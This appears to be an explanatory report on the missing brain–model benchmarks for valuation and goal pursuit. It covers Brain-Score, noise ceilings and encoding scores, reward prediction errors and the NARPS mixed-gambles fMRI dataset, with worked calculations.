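# Missing datasets and benchmarks for comparing brains and AI models on valuation and goal pursuit

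## What a brain–model benchmark is and what one for valuation would measure

Researchers compare AI models with brains by measuring how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. A brain–model benchmark standardizes this comparison by providing a fixed set of brain recordings, a scoring rule and a ceiling on the score, so that anyone can test any model in the same way. People who build vision or language models can download such recordings, run public code and compare their results with those of earlier models. No comparable benchmark exists for models of wanting or choosing. Many recordings exist of people and animals weighing up rewards, but different laboratories made them for different purposes, and they have no common scoring rule or ceiling.

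Researchers now routinely compare AI models of perception and language with existing brain recordings. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026), researchers fitted 80 pretrained vision models to two brain regions in each of eight people, using recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of brain responses to photographs. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), researchers used the public platform Brain-Score to compare language models trained on short stories with others trained on program code, across five sets of recordings.

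One-off tests of this kind exist for decision-making too. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) used features from inside a language model to predict the brain activity of people making two-step decisions. The average correlation was 0.355, against 0.205 for Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. To save computing time, the researchers analysed a subset of 10 participants. If another team picked a different ten, the two results could not be fairly compared. It is also unclear whether 0.355 is close to the best possible correlation for those recordings or far below it.

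In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) require a benchmark to include recordings, the steps for repeating the experiment on a model, and one unambiguous measure of how well the model matches the recordings. They also say that benchmarking makes sense only once a field has clear inputs and outputs, reasonably well-known brain areas, some data and an easy way to collect more, and at least a first generation of models that do the task. Valuation, the judging of how good an option or outcome is, meets many of these conditions. A choice between two gambles is a clear output, and a large literature points to particular brain areas. The inputs are less clear, because a hungry person and a full one can value the same sandwich differently. A lack of data is the larger obstacle for valuation, whereas Schrimpf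 and colleagues reported that it was not their most pressing problem for vision.

### A comparison, step by step

A volunteer in a scanner looks at a long series of photographs. The usual method is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a slow, indirect sign of brain activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and for each photograph the researchers estimate one number per voxel for how strongly it responded. They then run the same photographs through the AI model and record the activity of its internal units.

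Next, the researchers fit a regression for each voxel, finding the weighted sum of the model's unit activities that best reproduces the voxel's responses. A regression of this kind, tested on data not used to fit it, is called an encoding model. Researchers usually leave the AI model unchanged and fit only the weights that link it to the brain. Because the units often outnumber the photographs, researchers favour ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

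Finally they predict the responses to photographs that they kept out of the fitting. The encoding score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity on this held-out data. A score on the data used for fitting would mean little, because a regression with thousands of weights can fit pure noise. Smaller choices also affect the score. For four of its five sets of recordings, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* kept all sentences from one passage or story on the same side of the split, so that overlap between neighbouring sentences could not inflate the score. It also averaged over all twelve layers of each model, which ruled out picking the highest-scoring layer after seeing the results. A benchmark fixes these choices in advance for everyone who uses it.

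*How to optimize neuroscience data utilization and experiment design* (Tuckute, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) describes linear regression and comparing patterns of similarity between stimuli as the two common ways to test artificial networks against brain data. Tuckute and colleagues take the popularity of the Natural Scenes Dataset as a sign of strong demand for reliable recordings across varied stimuli, rather than data collected to test one hypothesis. Most recordings of valuation were collected to test one hypothesis.

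### The noise ceiling

Because brain recordings are noisy, a voxel's measured response differs when a person sees the same photograph twice. No model can predict that difference from the photograph, so even a perfect model would fall short of a perfect score. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this noise, and researchers usually estimate it from repeated presentations of the same stimulus.

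Allen, St-Yves and colleagues, in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, give the formula that many later studies use:

ceiling (in percent) = 100 × s² / (s² + 1/n)

Here n is the number of presentations averaged, and s is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the standard deviation of a voxel's true response across images divided by the standard deviation of its recorded response across repeats of the same image. To estimate s, Allen and colleagues first rescale each voxel's responses to a total variance of 1. They then calculate the variance across the three presentations of each image and average it over all images to get the noise variance. The signal variance is 1 minus the noise variance.

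For a voxel with s = 0.3, s² is 0.09, so the ceiling with one presentation is 100 × 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8%.

| Presentations averaged (n) | Ceiling, as share of variance | Ceiling, as a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.69 |

All three rows describe the same voxel and differ only in the averaging. For comparison, Allen and colleagues report an average ceiling of 36% in visual cortex with three presentations, which corresponds to an s of about 0.43.

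The last column of the table matters because the formula gives the ceiling as a share of variance, while the encoding score is a correlation. A benchmark has to choose between two correct ways of putting them on the same scale. The first is to divide the correlation by the square root of the ceiling (as a fraction). If a model reaches a correlation of 0.30 in a voxel with a ceiling of 36%, the divisor is 0.60, and the model has reached half of the possible correlation. Dividing by 0.36 would wrongly give 83%, and Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that confusion on this point has produced misleading scores. The second way is to square the correlation and divide by the variance ceiling, as *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) does. In the same example, this gives 0.09 / 0.36, or a quarter of the explainable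 variance.

One of the formula's assumptions is awkward for valuation. Allen and colleagues assume that the image alone determines the signal, so anything else that changes between presentations counts as noise, even systematic changes in the brain's response. Maier and colleagues point out that the response to a stimulus can change once it becomes familiar, and they prove that such drift makes the usual estimates of the ceiling too low. This makes a model look better than it is. When researchers can establish only a lower bound on the ceiling, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the score divided by that bound. For example, a raw correlation of 0.20 and a lower bound of 0.50 give a range of 0.20 to 0.40.

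The formula cannot give a ceiling when a study shows each item only once, because there are no repeats from which to estimate the noise. Researchers can instead estimate the ceiling from how closely people agree with one another. But two people may value the same gamble differently, and this ceiling would treat that real difference as measurement error.

### Subjective value

Subjective value is how much an option is worth to one person or animal at one moment. Researchers can't measure it from the option alone, so they infer it from choices.

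The simplest method is to find a point of indifference. Suppose a person can choose between a coin toss for £20 and a sure sum. They take the toss when the sum is £5, take the money when it is £12, and have no preference at £8. The toss is worth £8 to them, although it pays £10 on average. The same method works without language. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) describes monkeys choosing between a safe amount of juice and a gamble on two equally likely amounts. At their point of indifference, the safe amount was larger than the gamble's average, so risk added value for these animals.

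Another method is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction, in which a person states the most they would pay for an item and a random draw then sets the price. They buy at the drawn price if it is no higher than their bid, and otherwise they buy nothing. Because the bid affects whether they buy but not the price they pay, their best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them.

In brain studies, researchers often fit a formula to a person's choices and use it to calculate a "subjective value" for every option the person saw. This value depends on the formula as well as on the person. The term also covers several quantities. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates the value of an outcome (winning £20), the value of an option (a coin toss for £20) and the difference in value between options (the toss versus a sure sum). A benchmark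 has to keep these quantities separate because the brain activity that goes with them differs. In *Testing models at the neural level* (Williams, Burke and colleagues, 2021), people chose between lotteries in a scanner. While they looked at the lotteries, activity in the striatum and several other areas rose and fell with the summed value of the two. When they decided, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the difference in value between them.

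### Reward prediction error

The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward received, plus what is now expected, and what was expected before. *Computational parametric mapping of functional neuroimaging data* has it in the standard form:

error = r + γ × V(now) − V(before)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V is the total future reward that the person or animal expects, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that shrinks rewards still to come. With γ = 1 for simplicity:

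- A light comes on that promises 4 points, when the person had expected 1: 0 + 4 − 1 = +3.
- Then 10 points arrive, with nothing more to come: 10 + 0 − 4 = +6.

If the light had promised 15 points, the same 10 would have produced an error of −5. As the first line shows, the formula needs the middle term because good news produces an error before any reward has arrived. The error then serves as a teaching signal. If a jump in expectation was predictable, the moments before it should have had a higher value, and the learner can raise that value without waiting for the reward. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* sets out this reasoning.

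Dopamine cells in the midbrain track this quantity closely. According to Schultz, they fire more than usual after a better-than-predicted reward, less than usual after a worse one, and do not respond to a fully predicted reward. Their responses also scale with subjective value. In monkeys, the same surplus of 0.15 ml of juice produced a stronger response in the range where extra juice added most to the animal's subjective value.

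To score a model on brain recordings of reward prediction errors, a benchmark has to take the model through the same trials, in the same order, as the person in the scanner. A reward of 10 points can produce a positive error, a negative one or none, depending on the earlier trials. By contrast, a vision model can process photographs in any order, because a photograph is the same input whenever it appears.

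### Goal pursuit and the value regions

Goal pursuit is choosing a sequence of actions to bring about an outcome, rather than rating or picking a single option. A player who fetches a key from across a room and then goes back to open a door is pursuing a goal. The key earns no points and is valuable only for what it makes possible later, which a recording of someone rating pictures of keys would not capture. The closest existing comparison is *Reason to Play* (2026), which used reasoning models to predict the brain activity of people learning to play games. Recordings of this kind need a log of every action alongside the brain data, because each player's moves determine what that player sees next.

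A benchmark also has to specify which brain regions it will score a model against. The value regions are the areas researchers most often link to subjective value: the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes), the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex (above the eye sockets), the striatum (deep beneath the cortex), and the dopamine cells of the midbrain (at the top of the brainstem). Some of the evidence for this list comes from studies with several kinds of goods. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* measured people's preferences for four categories of goods and found that activity in the lower striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed those preferences. The result held when any one category was left out.

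It is less certain which other regions belong on the list. The same study found value-related activity in the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, and Williams and colleagues found it in the insula and the outer prefrontal cortex. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, warn that mixing tasks and goods across studies may distort the list, so they based their meta-analysis on a single task, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction. This uncertainty is manageable if a benchmark's designers choose its regions of interest, the areas over which it scores a model, before anyone looks at the results.

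### Why choices alone are not enough

Two systems can make nearly the same choices and still compute value differently. Williams and colleagues tested this by comparing theories of how people value gambles. Prospect theory holds that people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities. The mean-variance-skewness model, from finance, scores a gamble by the average, spread and asymmetry of its outcomes. In older data on fifty-fifty gambles, prospect theory and a simpler version of the finance model, without skewness, predicted the same choice on 88% of trials. Williams and colleagues then selected lotteries to distinguish the theories and scanned people choosing between them, but the two theories still predicted the same choice on 87% of trials. Prospect theory fitted the choices clearly better. It also better fitted activity in the striatum and part of the parietal cortex,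 while the finance model better fitted two prefrontal areas, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. A third theory, expected utility, was not the best fit in any of these areas. The study covers only one task and three theories, but it is direct evidence that brain recordings can separate accounts of value that behaviour barely distinguishes.

People who study AI face the same problem with language models. Developers train these models partly on human ratings of their answers, and Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that ratings capture only part of how people value things. A model could learn to match people's choices in familiar cases through a different process, then choose differently in unfamiliar ones. More tests of its choices would reveal this only if they happened to include cases where the two processes lead to different choices. Scoring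 the model against the brain's value regions would provide a second source of evidence, though a high score would not settle the question by itself. Regression picks up anything that correlates with value, including the size of the numbers on the screen, so a valuation benchmark would have to score plain amounts and probabilities as a baseline and credit each AI model only with what it predicts beyond them.

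## Brain-Score and the Natural Scenes Dataset: what perception and language already have

Brain-Score is the best-known collection of brain–model benchmarks. Martin Schrimpf began the open-source platform as a doctoral project at MIT, and MIT Quest now develops it with EPFL, the Swiss institute where he is on the faculty. Researchers upload models of vision or language, and the platform compares them with brain activity and behaviour from dozens of experiments.

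### How Brain-Score scores a model

Brain-Score separates a benchmark's experimental procedure, recordings and similarity measure, as its *New Benchmark Tutorial* explains. Researchers can therefore add new recordings or a new measure and reuse the existing parts. The data are stored in a standard table that labels each number with its stimulus, participant and voxel.

The benchmark scores a model by running the experiment on it. For a language benchmark, the code sets which brain system the model stands in for and which recording method it imitates, gives it the text from the experiment and collects its predictions. It then calculates a raw score and adjusts it for the ceiling. According to Brain-Score's *Benchmarks*, a final score of 0 means no match and 1 means a match at the ceiling.

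This works only if every model accepts the same commands. Schrimpf and colleagues therefore ask developers to commit to details such as which layer of the model corresponds to which brain area. A vision model must also take pixels as input, because any visual experiment can supply them, whereas a list of image properties would grow with each new experiment. Valuation has no obvious equivalent to pixels. A gamble can be presented to a model as a sentence, a picture, or two amounts and a probability, and the designers of a benchmark would have to choose one.

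Brain-Score often sets the ceilings by comparing people's data with other people's. For one set of fMRI recordings made while people read short passages, it tests how well the responses of all participants but one predict those of the remaining participant. For a set of reading times from 180 people and 10,256 words, it compares half of the participants with the other half and gets a ceiling of 0.858. A dummy model that produces random reading times has a raw correlation of about 0.010 with the real ones, which gives a final score of about 0.012 when divided by the ceiling.

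Some benchmarks on the platform use a different scale. In a worked example for vision in Brain-Score's code repository, as of July 2024, the raw score is 0.225, the ceiling is 0.816 and the final score is 0.076. Dividing 0.225 by 0.816 gives 0.276, and squaring that gives 0.076. The final score is therefore a share of the explainable variance, while the score for reading times is a share of the best possible correlation.

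Developers submit a model by uploading its code to the website, and the platform runs the benchmarks automatically. Laboratories can contribute new benchmarks by the same route or by proposing a change to the public code. The platform can also score models on recordings that laboratories keep private, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test. As of July 2024, developers could run only a limited set of benchmarks on their own computers and had to submit the model for the rest.

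Brain-Score ranks models by their average score. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes the average used at the time, which was the mean of four scores. Two measured how well a model predicted responses in two visual areas of the monkey brain, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage in object recognition. The third measured how well the model matched people's answers about which object they had seen, and the fourth measured how well it predicted when an object's category became clear in IT. The leaderboard now averages over all its benchmarks.

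*How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) used Brain-Score data and found that neural and behavioural scores correlate only weakly, and sometimes negatively. Because the ranking uses an average, a model can climb it by improving on one kind of score while getting worse on the other. A valuation benchmark would probably have the same problem, since in the gambling study by Williams and colleagues the best theory of people's choices was not the best for every brain area. Separate scores for choices and brain activity would show such differences.

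### What the platforms cover

EBRAINS's *Test, Build, Apply*, the announcement of a 2025 talk by Schrimpf, reports more than 100 neural and behavioural benchmarks on Brain-Score. There are fewer sets of recordings than benchmarks, because one set can support several benchmarks that use different measures or different parts of the data.

Brain-Score does not list valuation among its domains. In November 2025 its code repository described its coverage as "domains such as vision and language", and MIT Quest's description named the same two in August 2026. Neither description mentions reward, subjective value or choices between goods. Some of the behavioural benchmarks do compare a model's choices with people's, but these choices, such as which object a picture showed, have a correct answer and do not depend on how much anyone likes the object.

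BBScore, a smaller platform built by Stanford's NeuroAI laboratory, also has no benchmarks for reward, value or choice between goods. Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari (2026) list its benchmarks in *BBScore*, a set of course slides dated 17 February. Some use brain recordings from people who looked at photographs, watched three-second videos or listened to stories, and from monkeys that looked at pictures of objects. The others are behavioural tests with videos and an artificial test with striped patterns.

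The BBScore benchmark closest to valuation and goal pursuit is Physion, in which people and models watch a video and predict whether objects will touch or where one of them will end up. Goal pursuit depends on predictions like these. But no outcome in Physion is better for the viewer than any other, and the benchmark has no brain recordings.

### The recordings behind the scores

Many of these comparisons use the Natural Scenes Dataset. Allen and colleagues scanned eight people in 30 to 40 sessions each, over about a year, with a 7-tesla scanner. (Most fMRI studies use 3 tesla; a stronger magnet gives a clearer signal from smaller voxels.) Each person saw between 9,000 and 10,000 different photographs of everyday scenes, up to three times each. Each photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap. Someone who completed all 40 sessions saw 30,000 presentations,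 which took about 33 hours.

All eight people saw a shared set of about 1,000 photographs, and each person also saw a large set that no one else saw. The individual sets provide variety for fitting encoding models, and the shared set lets researchers compare people. BBScore uses only responses to the shared photographs from the four people who completed every session. It also excludes voxels with a signal-to-noise ratio below 0.2. For a voxel at that threshold, with three presentations of each photograph, even a perfect model could explain only about 11% of the variance.

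For language, BBScore uses recordings that LeBel and colleagues published in 2023. Eight people listened to 27 autobiographical stories from the podcast *The Moth Radio Hour* in a 3-tesla scanner. Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari give the total as about 370 minutes and 78,893 words per person. In each of five sessions, the participants heard four or five new stories and the same test story. The scanner measured the whole cortex every two seconds, so researchers can match a model's activity to the recording in two-second steps, with a four-second delay because blood flow responds slowly.

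BBScore's other two sets of recordings also compromise between variety and repetition. BOLD Moments contains fMRI responses to short videos, and the THINGS Ventral Spiking Dataset contains electrode recordings from monkeys.

| Recordings | Participants | Method | Stimuli | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Scenes Dataset | 8 people | fMRI, 7 tesla | 9,000–10,000 photographs per person | up to 3 |
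| BOLD Moments | 10 people | fMRI, 3 tesla | 1,102 three-second videos | 3 for 1,000 videos, 10 for the other 102 |
| Podcast stories | 8 people | fMRI, 3 tesla | 27 stories | one story repeated in every session |
| THINGS Ventral Spiking Dataset | 2 monkeys | electrodes | 22,248 images | 30 for 100 test images |

Three of the four studies repeated a small test set more often than their other items. A precise noise ceiling requires repeats, but an encoding model learns more from a thousand new items than from a hundred items presented ten times each. Limiting the heavy repetition to a small test set gives a precise ceiling and leaves most of the scanner time for other items.

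### Why other researchers can reuse them

The experimenters chose every photograph, video and story in advance, and participants' actions could not change what came next. Another team can therefore give a model the same input years later. Because participants shared at least some of the stimuli, researchers can also measure how well one person's brain responses predict another's, and they can use the repeated stimuli to estimate how much of each response is noise.

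The participants also had very little to do. People in the Natural Scenes Dataset pressed a button to report whether they had seen a photograph before, but their answers did not affect which photograph came next. Participants in the language study only listened. A model can therefore go through the same experiments without having to take actions, remember past winnings or follow a strategy.

These features allow larger comparisons than any single laboratory's experiment was designed for. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *scaling brain models*, scored more than 600 models on eight datasets to find out which resources, such as more training, make models more similar to the visual cortex. The 2025 Algonauts competition similarly scored its entries on brain recordings of people watching films.

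Recordings from passive viewers can overstate how well models match the brain during a task. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) showed two macaque monkeys the same 1,320 images, once while the animals only looked and once while they had to identify objects. The 38 vision models tested predicted activity in inferior temporal cortex (IT) better when the monkeys only looked. The difference was modest overall and much larger late in the response (170 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared) than early (70 to 100 milliseconds). Activity during the task also better predicted which images the animals would identify correctly.

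Fide and colleagues nevertheless defend large passive datasets, because the difference was small and passive data captured the early response well. Their argument is reasonable for vision, where a passive viewer still sees the image. It applies less easily to valuation, where researchers need at least some choices from participants to infer what the options are worth to them.

### Holding a model to the brain-to-brain standard

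A noise ceiling based on repeats applies to one person's brain at a time. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, argue that researchers should also report how well one brain predicts another. This figure is typically lower than the ceiling from repeats, so a model can appear to have much room for improvement when it already predicts each brain about as well as the other brains do.

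They propose turning this into a test. The researcher chooses a measure of similarity, corrects it for noise and applies it to every pair of brains, then to the model paired with each brain. The model passes if a statistical test finds no reliable difference between the two sets of scores, and if the model is not systematically further from the brains than they are from each other. A complete model of an organism would have to pass the same test on behaviour.

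By this standard, models have little room left to improve on some visual recordings. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the brain-to-brain level on a widely used set of recordings from monkey IT, and on human fMRI responses to natural stimuli. They therefore recommend creating new benchmarks over pursuing small gains on the old ones. Models still fall short of that level for human hearing and language, and far short for the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys. The dorsomedial frontal result is the most relevant to valuation, because two of the value regions are frontal and this is the only frontal area among their examples.

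Critics often worry that people will tune their models to a benchmark's score and lose sight of what it was supposed to measure. Feather and colleagues answer that their test does not depend on any one measure of similarity. They add that neural scores have levelled off or fallen in several areas, whereas successful tuning would have raised them.

The test can also be too easy when recordings are short or noisy, because brains then appear to agree less than they do, which lowers the standard. Feather and colleagues accept this but attribute it to the data. They suggest checking whether agreement between brains keeps rising as researchers add neurons, stimuli or repeats. If it does, the recordings are still too small to set a fair standard.

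The number of brains matters as well. Eight people form 28 pairs, but two monkeys form only one. With a single pair, a statistical test will rarely detect a difference, so a poor model could pass. Even with better data, more than one model may pass. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared vision models in this way and found that many different ones matched the brain equally well. It proposes that a model of one brain region should also have to reproduce that region's pattern of similarity to other regions.

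For valuation, the brain-to-brain standard could also be low because people's preferences differ, and a model that captured nobody's preferences might then pass. Feather and colleagues anticipate a similar problem for higher cognition, where people use different strategies, and recommend measures that identify what individuals have in common. Researchers studying value could compare two people's responses to options matched by how much each person values them, instead of responses to the same option.

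### Predicting the model from the brain

An encoding score can be high even when most of a model has no counterpart in the brain, because the regression needs only some useful units and can give the others weights close to zero. *Reverse Predictivity* (Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, March 2026) tests for this problem by reversing the regression, using recorded neurons in IT to predict the activity of each unit in a model.

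According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the stimuli were 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and faces, against varied backgrounds. A further 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other stylised versions. Models that predicted the neurons well explained about 50% of the variance in their responses, but the neurons could not predict many of the models' units. Neurons in two monkeys predicted each other about equally well. The model units that the neurons could predict were also more useful for predicting behaviour.

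Some of this could be due to the recordings. A model has thousands of units to predict from, while an experiment may record only a few hundred neurons, so predicting the model's units from neurons would be harder even if the model were very good. The comparison between monkeys does not fully rule out this explanation, because the number of neurons is limited on both sides.

Later work shows that the model matters too. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) kept the same 168 recording sites and changed only how they trained a vision model. They added a penalty that concentrated the model's activity in fewer dimensions (independent patterns of variation across its units). The share of variance in the model's units that the neurons could explain rose from 12% to 29%.

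The improvement came with less accurate predictions in the usual direction, from model to neurons. Kostousov and colleagues call this loss modest, but the combined score they report for both directions, 31%, implies that the retrained model explained only about a third of the variance in the neurons. The improvement may also have occurred because the model's activity had fewer dimensions after retraining, which would make it easier to predict from a small number of neurons whether or not it resembled brain activity. The experiment therefore shows that training can reduce the asymmetry, but not that the retrained model works more like a brain.

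Muzellec wants researchers to keep working with these models, which she calls the strongest available hypotheses about the mechanisms of brain function in the summary of a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*. She reports that making a model larger, or training it for a single task, tends to raise the usual score and lower the reverse one, while training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks can improve both. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* restricts the regression instead. It looks for the strictest kind of mapping that still links one animal's responses accurately to another's, then allows only that kind between model and brain, in both directions.

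A valuation benchmark could adopt the reverse test with little new software, since BBScore already includes regressions in both directions. But many of a language model's units presumably help with grammar or factual knowledge, and there is no reason to expect neurons in the striatum to predict those units. A low average over all units would therefore be weak evidence about how the model handles value. Researchers could instead use one set of trials to identify the units that track value, then test on a separate set whether the brain recordings predict them.

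## The mixed-gambles dataset: 108 people, 256 gambles, each seen once

The natural starting point for a valuation benchmark is a set of fMRI recordings from the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS). The organisers scanned people who were deciding whether to accept gambles, then gave the same recordings to 70 research teams to find out how much the results of an fMRI study depend on who analyses the data.

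*fMRI data of mixed gambles from the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction* (Botvinik-Nezer, Iwanir and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants accepted or rejected gambles with a 50/50 chance of winning one amount or losing another. On each trial, the possible gain appeared in green with a plus sign and the possible loss in red with a minus sign. Participants had up to four seconds to press one of four buttons, which let them accept or reject the gamble, strongly or weakly. A new gamble appeared about every seven seconds. Each participant completed four 453-second runs of 64 gambles, so the whole task took about half an hour.

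The experiment had two versions, with 54 people in each. In both, the possible loss ranged from 5 to 20 Israeli shekels in steps of 1. The possible gain ranged from 10 to 40 in steps of 2 in one version, and from 5 to 20 in steps of 1 in the other. Each version had 16 gains and 16 losses, and each person saw all 256 combinations once.

The experimenters gave every participant 20 shekels (about $5) in cash beforehand. They explained that they would pick one trial at random at the end and play it for real money if the participant had accepted it. Any trial could count, so participants had a reason to answer each one honestly. Participants did not learn the outcome of any gamble while in the scanner, so the recordings contain responses to options but not to wins or losses, and researchers cannot use them to test models of reward prediction errors.

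### Loss aversion

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Researchers usually measure it by fitting a logistic regression to a person's choices:

probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × gain − c × loss))

The ratio c / b, often written λ, is the person's loss aversion. If λ is 2 and a is zero, the person is indifferent to a gamble that could win 20 or lose 10.

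The NARPS task comes from *The Neural Basis of Loss Aversion in Decision-Making Under Risk* (Tom, Fox and colleagues, 2007), which scanned 16 people. Their median λ was 1.93, and individuals ranged from 0.99 to 6.75. Earlier studies had suggested a λ of about 2, so Tom and colleagues made the range of gains twice as large as the range of losses. This way, most people would find some gambles attractive, some unattractive and some in between.

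In the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, activity rose with the possible gain and fell with the possible loss. The fall was steeper than the rise in the striatum for 14 of the 16 people, and in the prefrontal area for 13. No brain area became reliably more active as the possible loss grew. This counts against the idea that fear or anxiety produces loss aversion, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a weak effect.

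Other evidence points to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe associated with fear. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues cite a study in which two people with damage to both amygdalae showed no loss aversion, while similar people without the damage did. That study used equal ranges of gains and losses, so NARPS included both versions to see whether the ranges explained the disagreement.

The ranges affect choices. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* (Brochard, Daunizeau and Kahnt, 2024) reanalysed the NARPS data and found an average λ of about 1.5 in the group with gains up to 40 and about 1.04 in the group with gains up to 20 (reported as logarithms, 0.41 and 0.037). Both groups started at about 1.3 and differed reliably after 32 trials. How much someone values a gamble therefore depends partly on the gambles they have already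 seen, so a benchmark would have to give a model those earlier gambles too.

### Why it is a good candidate

Anyone can download the recordings, both raw and preprocessed, in a standard file format from the public repository OpenNeuro. Preprocessing cleans the data before analysis, for example by correcting for head movement and aligning each brain to a common template. The experimenters tilted the scanner's slices to reduce signal loss in the lower frontal lobes, where two of the value regions are.

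The design also suits a benchmark because participants' responses did not affect what came next, as in the vision and language recordings. Participants failed to answer in time on only 0.7% of trials. Their choices also fit a simple account of value. In Brochard and colleagues' analysis, a logistic regression on gain and loss reproduced 91% of choices in the group with smaller gains and 87% in the other, weighting acceptances and rejections equally.

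Researchers still use the dataset to test new methods. *SIMBA*, for example, applies a new statistical model of brain activity to the group with equal ranges.

The designers of a benchmark would need to fix a list of participants and decide whether to include those with doubtful data. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues kept one participant who seems to have swapped the accept and reject buttons, because their exclusion rules did not cover this. They also kept another whose head moved so much that they left the person out of their own check of the data.

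### No gamble appears twice

Each person saw each gamble once, so no one can calculate a noise ceiling for individual gambles within a person. There are three substitutes, and each requires an extra assumption.

One option is to treat similar gambles as repeats. Tom and colleagues merged their grid of 16 gains and 16 losses into 16 blocks, each with four neighbouring gains and four neighbouring losses. The NARPS experimenters spread the gambles from each such block over the four runs, so a researcher can test how well a block's average response in two runs predicts its average in the other two. This assumes that all 16 gambles in a block have the same value, which is approximately true if value is the gain minus twice the loss, because only about 6% of its variance then lies within blocks. But each person then has 16 data points instead of 256, and the method cannot test whether a model distinguishes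 between gambles in the same block.

The second substitute is agreement between people. The experimenters prepared eight sequences of gambles for each version, so six or seven people saw the same sequence. A researcher can test how well some of these people's responses predict the others'. This assumes that a gamble is worth the same to everyone, which is nearly true for most pairs of people. In the version with larger gains, the values of the 256 gambles for a person with a λ of 1 correlate at 0.95 with those for a person with a λ of 2. But the correlation is 0.68 between the least and most loss-averse people in the study by Tom and colleagues. Agreement can also be misleadingly high, because people who see the same sequence may tire or lose attention at similar points.

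The third is to fit each person's responses in three runs as a smooth function of gain and loss, then test the function on the fourth run. Its score is a lower bound on the ceiling, and researchers could report each model's result as a range, as Maier and colleagues recommend. This assumes that a smooth function captures most of the real signal. Any model that beat the function would show that the bound was too low.

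Noise in the response to a single gamble limits all three. Brochard and colleagues faced this problem in the closest existing comparison between models and these recordings. They built small artificial networks in which some units respond to gains and others to losses, and both feed into units that combine them. The connections stayed fixed in one version of the network and adjusted to the range of recent gambles in the other. The researchers fitted both versions to each participant's choices, then compared the networks' activity with fMRI activity in five parts of the orbitofrontal cortex and nearby prefrontal cortex.

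Among gambles whose average payoffs fell in the range both groups saw, people in the group with larger gains accepted 41%, compared with 54% in the other group. When Brochard and colleagues fitted a network to someone in one group and gave it the other group's gambles, only the adjusting version predicted the direction of this difference. Neither version matched the recorded brain activity significantly better than the other in any of the five areas.

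When Brochard and colleagues compared activity trial by trial, both networks matched almost every brain area. The researchers concluded that the single-trial estimates were too unreliable to tell the areas apart. Grouping trials by gain, loss or average payoff gave a more specific result, and the most consistent match was in the lateral part of Brodmann area 11. The choices were more informative than the brain recordings in this study, whereas in the gambling study by Williams and colleagues, the recordings helped to distinguish theories that predicted almost the same choices.

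A benchmark could still detect average differences between models. With 256 trials, the encoding score for one person has a standard error of roughly 0.06, which is large compared with the scores expected from such noisy data. Averaging over 54 people reduces the standard error to about 0.01. The dataset is therefore better suited to ranking models across a group than to testing whether a model captures one person's values.

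### What a model can earn by reading the numbers

Suppose a voxel tracks subjective value exactly, and that value is the gain minus twice the loss. A model that represents only the gain shown on the screen, and not value, will still predict some of the voxel's activity.

How much it predicts follows from the variances. For 16 equally spaced amounts, the variance is the square of the step size times (16² − 1) / 12, which is 21.25 for a step of 1 and 85 for a step of 2. Doubling the loss multiplies its variance by four, from 21.25 to 85. Each gain appears with each loss exactly once, so gain and loss are uncorrelated and their variances add:

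variance of value = variance of gain + 4 × variance of loss

The correlation between gain and value is then the square root of the gain's share of this total.

| | Gains 10–40 | Gains 5–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of gain | 85 | 21.25 |
| Variance of twice the loss | 85 | 85 |
| Variance of value | 170 | 106.25 |
| Correlation of value with gain | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of value with loss | −0.71 | −0.89 |

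If noise limits this voxel's encoding score to 0.30, a model that uses only the gain will score about 0.21 in the first version and 0.13 in the second. A model that uses only the loss will score 0.27 in the second version. The minus sign in the table doesn't affect the score, because the regression can give the loss a negative weight.

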